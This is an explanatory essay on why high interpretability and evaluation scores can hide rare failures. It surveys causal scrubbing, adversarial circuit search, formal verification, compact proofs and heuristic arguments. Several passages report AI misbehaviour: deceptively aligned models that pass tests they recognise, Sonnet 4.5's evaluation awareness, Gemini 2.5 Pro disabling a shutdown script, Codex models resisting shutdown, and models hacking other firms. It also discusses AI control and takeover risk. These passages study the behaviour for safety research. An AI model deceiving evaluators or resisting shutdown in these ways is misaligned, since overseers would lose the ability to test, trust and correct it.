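An analyst cannot tell from a score of 99.9% whether the missing 0.1% is harmless noise spread over every input or a single enormous effect on a few of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes this difficulty in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower approximation error. Zero error would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and the team could not tell what a smaller, nonzero error meant for what the method could do.

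### When use differs from the test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in the test. Suppose the false answer concerns loans between companies in the same group, which came up in one test question in 100,000. The company then buys a foreign competitor, and such loans now come up in one question in 100. The model hasn't changed, but over 10 million uses it will now give 100,000 false answers instead of 100. A larger test with the old mix of questions would only measure the old rate more precisely.

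How much protection remains depends on how far the mix can change. Let D be the distribution of test questions, Q the distribution in use, and w the largest factor by which any question is more common under Q than under D. With d(x) as the error on question x, as before,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[d(x)] \le w \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[d(x)]$$

If no question is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w, so it can at most double when w is 2. For the loans, w is 1,000. Multiplying the 0.3% bound from a clean test of 1,000 questions by 1,000 gives 300%, which sets no limit. If a question that could not have appeared in the test comes up in use, no finite w exists.

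The company could collect questions from actual use and test on those. This works well for gradual changes if the company can tolerate the failures that happen before it has collected enough questions. A readable explanation of the model's mechanism might also show in advance where the model will go wrong. Google DeepMind tested a version of this idea with a classifier built from a few readable features of a sparse autoencoder. The team predicted that the classifier would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. This result covers only one technique, but it means that researchers need to demonstrate robustness separately even when an explanation is easy to read.

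### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use creates a further gap, which better sampling may not close. Let r be the share of test questions that the model recognises as tests and answers honestly, and u the rate of false answers on the rest. The failure rate in the test is then

$$(1 - r)\,u$$

The accounts model's rate of one in 100,000 fits an honest model with a rare fault (r = 0, u = 0.00001). It fits the deceptively aligned version of the model (r = 0.99999, u = 1) equally well. Over 10 million uses, the honest model would give about 100 false answers, while the deceptively aligned one could give 10 million.

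Something like this happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then derived a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting this vector while the model ran weakened its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A simulator told that "this model never misbehaves" would have predicted all the original results correctly.

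The case is good evidence that a perfect test record can depend on the model's knowing that it is being tested, but much weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave without that knowledge. The steering only partially suppressed the awareness. The subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks researchers must check for it. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it misbehave more. The 8% is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since Google DeepMind regards current alignment tests as highly contrived.

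More realistic test questions help only if the model cannot recognise them as tests. Google DeepMind points out that a model can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing tests. This problem is harder than an ordinary change in the mix of questions, because the sample must be representative and the model must also be unable to detect that it is a test.

### Explanations chosen for their scores

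Scores become less informative when researchers use them to choose explanations. Suppose a team writes 100 explanations, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The highest score will be about 83% by chance alone. Careful researchers remove this error by testing the chosen explanation again on new questions.

Testing on new questions of the same kind does not help if the higher-scoring explanation is less useful for finding the failures that matter. Suppose the team adds the rare mechanism to the explanation of the accounts model, but describes it a little too broadly. The simulator now correctly predicts the one false answer in 100,000, but also wrongly predicts false answers to ten questions in 100,000 that the model answers honestly. Accuracy falls by 0.009 percentage points. A procedure that keeps whichever explanation scores higher will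 therefore remove the mechanism from the explanation, although an auditor would gladly check eleven answers to find the false one.

Google DeepMind warns of the same danger in the tasks it recommends for measuring progress. In its example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could do extremely well on a benchmark full of them and fail on strategic deception. Training can also improve how an explanation reads without making it reliable. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, trained self-explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong.

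Selection can also act on the model under study. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) observes that companies work hard to make a released model's answers look friendly, but do much less of this with experimental models. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work in the laboratory and fail on a commercial product. The commenter concludes that, in real products, a model's internal activity may be more trustworthy than its answers. That advantage would shrink if developers trained models against their own interpretability tools.

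### Whether safety work needs more than this

None of the researchers discussed below claims that a high average score proves a model safe. They disagree about whether anything much better is possible, and so about what safety researchers should work on.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers could find jailbreaks, which trick a model into revealing dangerous information, only empirically. He hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Showing that all jailbreaks are blocked requires a claim about the worst input, which no sample of prompts can support.

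Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but faking its internal processing would be much harder. He now thinks that interpretability also fails to meet the standard this argument applies to behavioural tests. Researchers' tools miss features, nobody has a correct answer to compare an interpretation with, and models may contain many small, untidy rules alongside the parts that people can understand. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be informative, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody knows whether understanding 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

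A commenter on the essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied. A further reply pointed out that the exact numerical values in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activity can carry information that the features' descriptions omit, so the part that runs could still do things nobody has understood. The suggestion therefore works only if "understood" means more than a high score for variance explained.

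#### How far layers of evidence can go

Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, needs little compute, so it could check everything and pass suspicious cases to a method that needs more, such as a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes because they are simple and they work. A new safeguard can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the existing ones, as long as it makes different mistakes.

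How much each added safeguard helps depends on how often the safeguards miss the same actions. Suppose each one misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, two safeguards together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Three would therefore catch 99.9%, the figure Nanda tentatively offers as a meaning for "highly reliable". If the second safeguard catches only half of what the first one misses, the two together still miss 5%, and if it misses all the same actions as the first, they still miss 10%.

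To measure how much the safeguards' misses overlap, testers need examples of dangerous actions that the first safeguard missed, and for rare failures they lack these examples. A model that is trying to avoid detection would also look for actions that pass every safeguard. Combining safeguards is a sensible way to reduce risk, but multiplying their average miss rates will usually overstate the protection they give together.

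Research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to, offers one way to rely less on averages. According to a commenter on Nanda's essay, such research usually assumes that methods like reading a model's reasoning do not work, and relies mostly on what the model is unable to do. For example, a company could require a second signature before the accounts model can release a payment. As long as the model cannot get round that rule, the protection would hold whatever the unexplained part of the model contains. But the rule makes the model less useful, and it depends on people judging the model's abilities correctly.

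#### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind argues that researchers should stop treating complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and measure themselves by practical tasks. Nanda belongs to the team, so its statement and his essay make largely the same argument and are not independent support for it. The best evidence for this argument is the Sonnet 4.5 case, where researchers with a very incomplete understanding of the model repaired a test that had stopped working. The steering vector also did better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into.

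The case is evidence that partial understanding can expose a problem. It is weaker evidence that partial understanding can show no problem remains, because nobody knows what the rate would have been with the awareness completely removed. The practical tasks are also samples, so they have the same gaps as any other test. Google DeepMind accepts this and tells researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from what they care about.

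One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, complains that much of the field has become "marginalist", meaning that its projects do not even aspire to solve misalignment. Another commenter answers that many people believe such approaches can reduce risk substantially, and that nearly all progress in the world comes about this way. Who is right depends partly on whether the harm from failures adds up or a single failure decides everything. If p is the failure rate and N the number of uses, the chance of getting through without any failure is approximately

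$$e^{-pN}$$

Reducing the accounts model's failure rate tenfold, to one in a million, cuts the expected number of false answers over 10 million uses from 100 to 10. This helps a lot if each false answer costs 10 euros, but hardly at all if a single one would ruin the company, because the chance of having none is still only about 0.005%. A 99% chance of having none would require a failure rate of one in a billion. Establishing that rate would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, or an argument that does not rely on sampling.

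#### The case for aiming higher

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which the OpenAI interpretability researcher Gao wrote in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Two of Gao's arguments address problems that more test questions cannot solve. The first is that internal evidence can separate hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as hypotheses about whether a model is scheming. The second is that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of applying it to future models, or at least of seeing in advance that it will fail.

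Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, and Gao's view that the techniques will extend to existing models is a guess. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding researchers have devised.

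The measures Gao proposes do not by themselves remove the problem of averages. One replaces a model's activations with those a simulator predicts from the explanations, then checks that the model performs as well as before. If the explanations of the accounts model omitted the mechanism behind its false answer, the replacement would make that answer honest. Measured performance would rise by 0.001 percentage points, and the model would pass the check. A high score on this measure therefore would not establish the full understanding that would reveal the mechanism.

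A commenter on the same essay doubts that full understanding is possible. In the commenter's view, answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure in the model makes the answer wrong, and models contain more detail than a person can keep in mind. Good but fallible arguments are also hard to make in practice, partly because some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others. The commenter adds that someone who settles for such arguments is doing much the same work as the pragmatists. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify trying.

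#### Christiano's estimate

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned in 2026 to run it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that people could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

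His main reason is that he expects the failures to be correlated, which bears directly on the case for layers. If very capable models come to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set up the details, all attempts to shape their aims through training could fail together. Monitoring and control could also fail together once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Detecting misalignment would still be a useful warning, but developers might have no good response.

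The other 70–80% of cases in this estimate are not necessarily safe. In the discussion below his post, Christiano explains that the methods might work in principle but developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. Even if the methods break down, people might avoid a takeover by inventing new ones or agreeing not to build AI that they cannot control. He thinks poor application is likely enough to be one of the main arguments against working on a project like his.

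One critic in the discussion thinks Christiano is too generous to current methods. The critic argues that most alignment work consists of training models in environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that nothing companies have deployed has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. As an example, the critic notes that companies took weeks to notice their models were hacking into other firms. Christiano replies that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. The hacking example shows poor supervision, which supports Christiano's worry about how methods are applied at least as well as it supports the claim that they cannot scale. Neither of them derives a probability from data, so the 20–30% figure is best read as an informed guess by someone with a stake in the alternative.

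Christiano and Nanda are closer than their conclusions suggest. Like Christiano, Nanda expects no existing method to be highly reliable against superintelligence, and he thinks the best hope for a better one may be AI systems that do the research before superintelligence arrives. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic and short of human attention, so he wants people to develop new approaches beforehand, although he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He wants explanations that would let researchers predict that a model will stop telling the truth once it no longer believes it is in training. Researchers cannot predict this from an average score over training questions, but Christiano acknowledges that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks as thoroughly as it wants to.

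The arithmetic supports Gao and Christiano's view that more than an average score is needed. When one failure could be irreversible, the failures that a high average doesn't rule out matter too much to ignore, and adding more tests of the same kind is either impractical or useless. The evidence favours Nanda and Google DeepMind on what researchers can deliver today, since their methods have already found faults in large models. A developer deciding on a release this year has little choice but to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, and should limit what the system can do accordingly.

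### Uses that an average serves well

Average scores are a good basis for decisions when the stakes are low. The company can use a sample of ordinary questions to estimate how many 10-euro mistakes the accounts model will make, and set money aside for them. This works only if the sampled questions resemble those the model gets in use, and if nobody can profit by choosing questions it gets wrong.

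Averages are also suitable for comparing methods. About a thousand questions are enough to show whether step-by-step reasoning helps a simulator more than a list of influential words, because the differences amount to several percentage points. Averages are also useful for choosing the first filter in a monitoring system, because the filter's average false-alarm rate determines how many cases the more resource-intensive checks must handle, although it doesn't show whether the filter will catch a rare attack.

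Another good use is explaining a fault that people have already seen, because the behaviour is then common enough to test. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut down its computer while it was solving mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. The team predicted that clearer instructions would stop the behaviour and added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, after which the model always complied. The prediction concerned one model in one situation, and repeated trials could test it directly. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

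## Searching for the worst input and proving a bound

A prediction test compares outputs or activations, so an explanation can pass it while describing the wrong mechanism. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the mechanism itself. If a part of a network matters only because it carries a certain piece of information, an experimenter can swap its activation for any other that carries the same information, and the network should work as well as before.

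### Causal scrubbing

For example, a network might read three numbers and output "true" if the first or the second exceeds 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing relevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may then replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), since 8 also exceeds 3. C's activation may come from any input.

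Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For each component in the explanation, the procedure picks a random input that agrees with the original on the information the component supposedly carries, and builds the component's activation recursively from that input. Components outside the explanation get their activations from random inputs, so these activations have a normal size but no connection with the original input. Setting them to zero would be simpler but could put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

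The experimenter then measures the loss, the error that training reduces, averaged over many inputs. The share of performance recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where L_shuffled is the loss when the experimenter assigns the correct answers to inputs at random.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The explanation covered three attention heads and the checks they perform. It recovered 88% of performance with added detail about where two of the heads get their information, 84% with added detail about the third head, and 72% with both. More detail permits more replacements, so the explanation can be wrong in more places. Redwood also tested a two-layer language model that continues repeated phrases, predicting B after "A B ... A". A simple explanation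 recovered only 35%, and a revised one that let information through additional paths recovered 86%.

It is unclear how good these figures are. One of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The same author believes nobody has yet explained anything beyond a toy model very faithfully, and says causal scrubbing helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability research.

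The test intervenes on the network's internal activations, but its score is still an average. Suppose one component of the accounts model detects the trigger for the false answer, and the explanation omits this component. Scrubbing replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random question, and one random question in 100,000 contains the trigger. The scrubbed model therefore still gives one false answer in 100,000, but now in response to arbitrary questions. Its average loss is unchanged, so the explanation recovers 100% of performance even though it omits the most important mechanism.

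A false explanation can even make a model look better than it is. Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, all with the answer 0 or 1. On a hard question, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 20, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that can't work out any of the answers guesses on easy questions and outputs "I don't know" on hard ones. Someone falsely claims that it outputs the correct answer on hard questions. To scrub a hard question whose answer is 1, the procedure picks any question on which, according to this explanation, the model outputs 1. Half of these are easy questions where the model happened to guess 1, so the scrubbed model answers half the hard questions correctly and averages 5 points on them instead of 0. This inflated score can hide an omission elsewhere in the explanation. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail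 to an explanation wherever that would change the score most, but had not worked out a complete version of this check.

### The inputs on which a circuit fails worst

A more direct alternative to averaging is to look at inputs individually and keep the worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task.

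Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the right name, in this case Tiffany. The other completes a span of years with a later year, such as 1695 or after for a dispute that began in 1694. The third circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's docstring should describe next.

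To run a circuit alone, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept its activations from the test sentence x and took everything else from another sentence x̃ built on a similar template. They then compared the full model's probabilities for the next word, M, with the circuit's, C, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_w M(w)\,\ln\frac{M(w)}{C(w)}$$

The sum is over all words w, and it is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is almost certain of one word and the circuit gives that word probability q, the divergence is about ln(1/q). A divergence of 0.59 then means q is 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means q is about one in 6,800.

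For each task, they drew a million pairs of test and replacement sentences. In one version, any replacement could be paired with any test sentence. In the other, replacements were matched to test sentences as in the original research, so in the names task both sentences mentioned the same place and object.

| Task | Mean, any replacement | Largest, any replacement | Mean, matched | Largest, matched |
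|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Allowing any replacement is a harsh test, because it also scrambles details that the circuits' discoverers had held fixed, and the averages are already poor. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the place and the object should not matter if the published account of the names circuit is right. The matched figures are better evidence that an average can mislead, because in them the names circuit looks good on average but its largest divergence is 15 times the mean.

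The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. In one matched case, Stephen and Jacob were at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to somebody. The model predicted "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not find those components. The circuit that predicts years did much better. Its most likely answer agreed with the model's even in the ten worst cases with any replacement allowed.

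#### Why a failed search proves little

The largest divergence in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, but sampling can give an upper limit on a quantile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the analyst uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples and a similar margin, and it still puts no limit on the divergence for the worst 0.1% of inputs.

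A search is also limited to the inputs it can generate. The sentences for the names task mentioned only eight objects, among them a ring, a bone and a computer. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb, and sampling more sentences with the same eight objects cannot answer that.

An optimiser that alters an input step by step to increase the divergence can find failures that random sampling would miss, but only if the divergence rises as the input gets closer to a failure. Suppose the accounts model misbehaves only when a question contains a certain string of ten lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion possible strings, and if nine correct letters have no more effect than none, the optimiser can only guess. A billion guesses would find the string with a probability of about 0.0007%. A search that finds no failure therefore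 rules out only the failures that this kind of search would probably have found.

### Certifying the neighbourhood of an input

For small networks, verification software can do what a search cannot and prove that a region contains no failure. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to find circuits with guarantees. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If f_G is the network, f_C the circuit, and Z the set of all images within a small distance of some chosen test images, the verifier has to establish that

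$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

This is a claim about the worst input in Z, which contains a continuous range of images and so can't be tested one image at a time. A second guarantee is that the circuit stays within δ for any activations of the network's other components that some image in a chosen region could produce.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the verifier can still certify what remains. Hadad and colleagues compared these circuits with ones found by the same procedure when it checked agreement only on sampled inputs. The circuits checked on samples stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network, while the certified ones did so in all cases. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging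 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and the guarantee about the other components took about 90 minutes.

Certification can also help find small circuits, which are easier to understand. Suppose a circuit contains one component that computes the right answer and two more that cancel each other out. Removing only one of the two breaks the circuit, so a procedure that removes one component at a time keeps both, although removing them together would do no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must satisfy both guarantees together and the possible activations meet a further mathematical condition. Under these conditions, adding components never breaks a valid circuit, and one pass of removals ends with a circuit from which no group of components can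 be removed without breaking it.

The networks in these experiments have between 8 and 72 components at the level of detail that Hadad and colleagues examined. The largest, an image classifier with 72 filters, is tiny even compared with GPT-2. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect the method to become more widely applicable as verifiers improve. A more serious limitation for the accounts model is that each guarantee covers only inputs close to a chosen one. A question about loans between companies is too different from a question about suppliers for a guarantee around one to cover the other.

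### Proving a bound over all inputs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee about a network's performance that accounts for every input, and used an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. They trained 151 minimal versions of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, each with one layer and one attention head. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

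Each network's attention head gives every number in the sequence a weight and passes on a weighted mix of what it reads. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the mix, and the head copies it to the output. The last number also has a small effect on the output through a direct path that bypasses the head.

The longest proof uses none of this and runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The operation count grows with the fifth power of the number of values an input can take, so this method is infeasible for anything much larger.

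A shorter proof is possible because the head produces a weighted mix. For the sequence 17, 5, 40, 12, the analyst needs to check only simpler sequences that keep 40 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and fill the other places with 40, 12 and just one of the remaining numbers, as in 17, 17, 40, 12. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The order of the numbers barely affects the network, so the analyst can assume the least favourable order without weakening the bound much. The amount of computation now grows with the cube of the number of values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

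Even shorter proofs avoid checking these combinations. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the analyst considers only the one that would do the most damage. The analyst also assumes that the direct path takes its most damaging value, whatever the last number is.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
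| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network further simplified | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Reducing the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. The last proof in the table saves no operations at this network size, although its simplifications would reduce part of the work in larger networks.

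#### What the theorem covers

The proved quantity is average accuracy over all inputs, each counted equally:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{accuracy on } x] \ge b$$

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the analyst sets every unexplained part of the network (the residual) to the values that most harm the network's performance. If the accuracy is still at least b, the actual values of the unexplained parts cannot bring it below b.

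A bound of 95.31% therefore allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, while the real networks give about 13,000 on average. The cubic bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. That gap is about 4,600 times the accounts model's failure rate, so a proof this loose could not distinguish the accounts model from one that never answers falsely. A theorem about the worst input would have to make a different claim, for instance that the network makes no mistake on any input from a given set.

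Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and then run the calculation on each of the 151 networks. An adversary who chose the weights could therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but could not make it false.

The proofs can also be used to grade explanations. Some of the short proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with a single pattern in which only the size of a number matters. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter when this pattern was closer to the real table. A wrong explanation would give a valid but loose bound, so its author could not gain by leaving out an inconvenient mechanism, as they could with an average prediction score.

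### Why the bounds loosen

The looseness comes from bounding connected parts of a network separately. Suppose two parts contribute the amounts f and g to the score of the right answer, and both depend on a quantity y that is either 0 or 1. Let f be 10y, and let g be −10y plus a small term between −1 and 1. Their sum is never below −1. An analyst who bounds the parts separately adds the lowest value of f, which is 0 when y is 0, to the lowest value of g, which is −11 when y is 1. This gives a bound of −11, which the sum can never reach because y cannot be 0 and 1 at the same time.

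An analyst who notices that g mostly follows y can get a better bound by adding the −10y to f before looking for the minimum. The first part is then always 0, the second is at least −1, and the bound is exact. Gross and colleagues use this trick in their sub-cubic proof, and without it the accuracy they can prove drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. Where the analyst doesn't understand how the parts relate, the bound has to allow for their worst combination, which makes it looser.

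These allowances multiply as a computation gets longer. Suppose a signal passes through n multiplications, and the analyst's simplified version of each factor leaves out an error of 10%. If all the errors push in the same direction, the relative error at the end is

$$(1 + 0.1)^n - 1$$

If the errors all line up, their combined size is 46% of the signal after four multiplications and about 44 times the signal after forty. If they are unrelated and as often positive as negative, their typical combined size is only about 20% after four multiplications and 70% after forty. A proof has to use the larger figure unless the analyst can show that the errors do not line up. Once the possible error exceeds the margin by which the right answer beats the others, the proof must count that input as a failure.

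Gross and colleagues ran into this even in their one-layer network. Its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. In the product, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an analyst can keep only that pattern and lose little. But simplifying each matrix before multiplying, and then assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. Multiplying the full matrices would solve the problem, but it requires the computation that the analyst simplified the matrices to avoid.

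The analyst needs to prove here that the leftovers are unrelated to each other, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason for this exists. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes more generally that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it.

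ARC is not a neutral judge of compact proofs, because it funded the research on them and has its own alternative to proof. Results from a one-layer network also cannot establish what is possible for large ones. Still, error bounds multiply, which becomes a bigger problem with every added layer, and faster verifiers would not remove it. ARC proposes to estimate the leftover terms instead of bounding them. Its estimate for the same networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but it has no guarantee.

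## Heuristic arguments: explaining a behaviour without proving it

An analyst who wants to estimate a leftover term instead of bounding it needs a default value to use until they learn more about how the parts of the network interact. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) took their default from mathematicians, who often estimate what they cannot prove by assuming that two quantities are unrelated. An estimate made this way is a heuristic argument.

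### The presumption of independence

Suppose an analyst knows the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but nothing about how they are related. The presumption of independence is to estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

If somebody later points out a correlation, the analyst revises the estimate. A proof cannot assume independence by default. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The default estimate for the average of XY is 1/4, which assumes that X and Y are independent. If the analyst can prove nothing else, the average could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and a proof has to use whichever end is worse.

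The digits of π are an example. Nobody knows of a reason why 0 should be more or less common than any other digit, so ARC's best guess is that one digit in ten is 0. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate for two neighbouring digits both being 0 is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100. If a mathematician then showed that half of all 0s have another 0 after them, the estimate would rise to one in 20.

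Prime numbers show how badly the default can fail. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, so the default estimate is that x and x + 2 are both prime for about one x in (ln N)². This predicts infinitely many such pairs, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability of 1 covers only uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that the analyst has overlooked a relation. For x and x + 2, the relations mathematicians have found so far together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

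Heuristic arguments are usually much easier to find than proofs. Unlike sampling, they give a reason for their conclusion. Someone who counts many pairs of primes may conclude that there are probably more, but the count doesn't explain why there should be. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures among Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists heuristic arguments about subjects from Fermat's last theorem to Conway's Game of Life, but Neyman found little earlier work on formal rules for them.

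Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. In ARC's example, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, and researchers conclude that the first helps activate the second. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels out this effect, but researchers assume that none does unless somebody finds one.

Measuring simulation accuracy requires a reader who understands the explanation, but a heuristic argument can be a formal object that only a program reads. ARC sees this as an advantage because some properties of a network may have no compact explanation that a person could follow. But people might learn only the final estimate from such an argument, and they would have to trust the program that produced it.

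### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues call such a program a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal expression Y for some number, such as a network's average error over a stated distribution of inputs, and a set of arguments Π, each of which points out something about the computation. It outputs G(Y | Π), a best guess at Y given those arguments. Like a proof checker, it evaluates the arguments it receives and does not look for its own. But it always gives a number, even when it has no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

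*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how arguments change a heuristic estimate. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimator gives the true sum, 78.

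Neural networks are harder because their parts depend on one another. In a small logic circuit from the 2022 paper, two AND gates feed a final gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. An estimator that treats every gate as independent puts the chance of a 1 at each AND gate at 3/8, and so estimates the final gate's chance as

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%$$

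The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and often agree. A better estimator would let users specify which correlations to track. Christiano and colleagues built one, but it often gave impossible answers, such as probabilities below 0 or above 1.

#### What a sensible estimator should do

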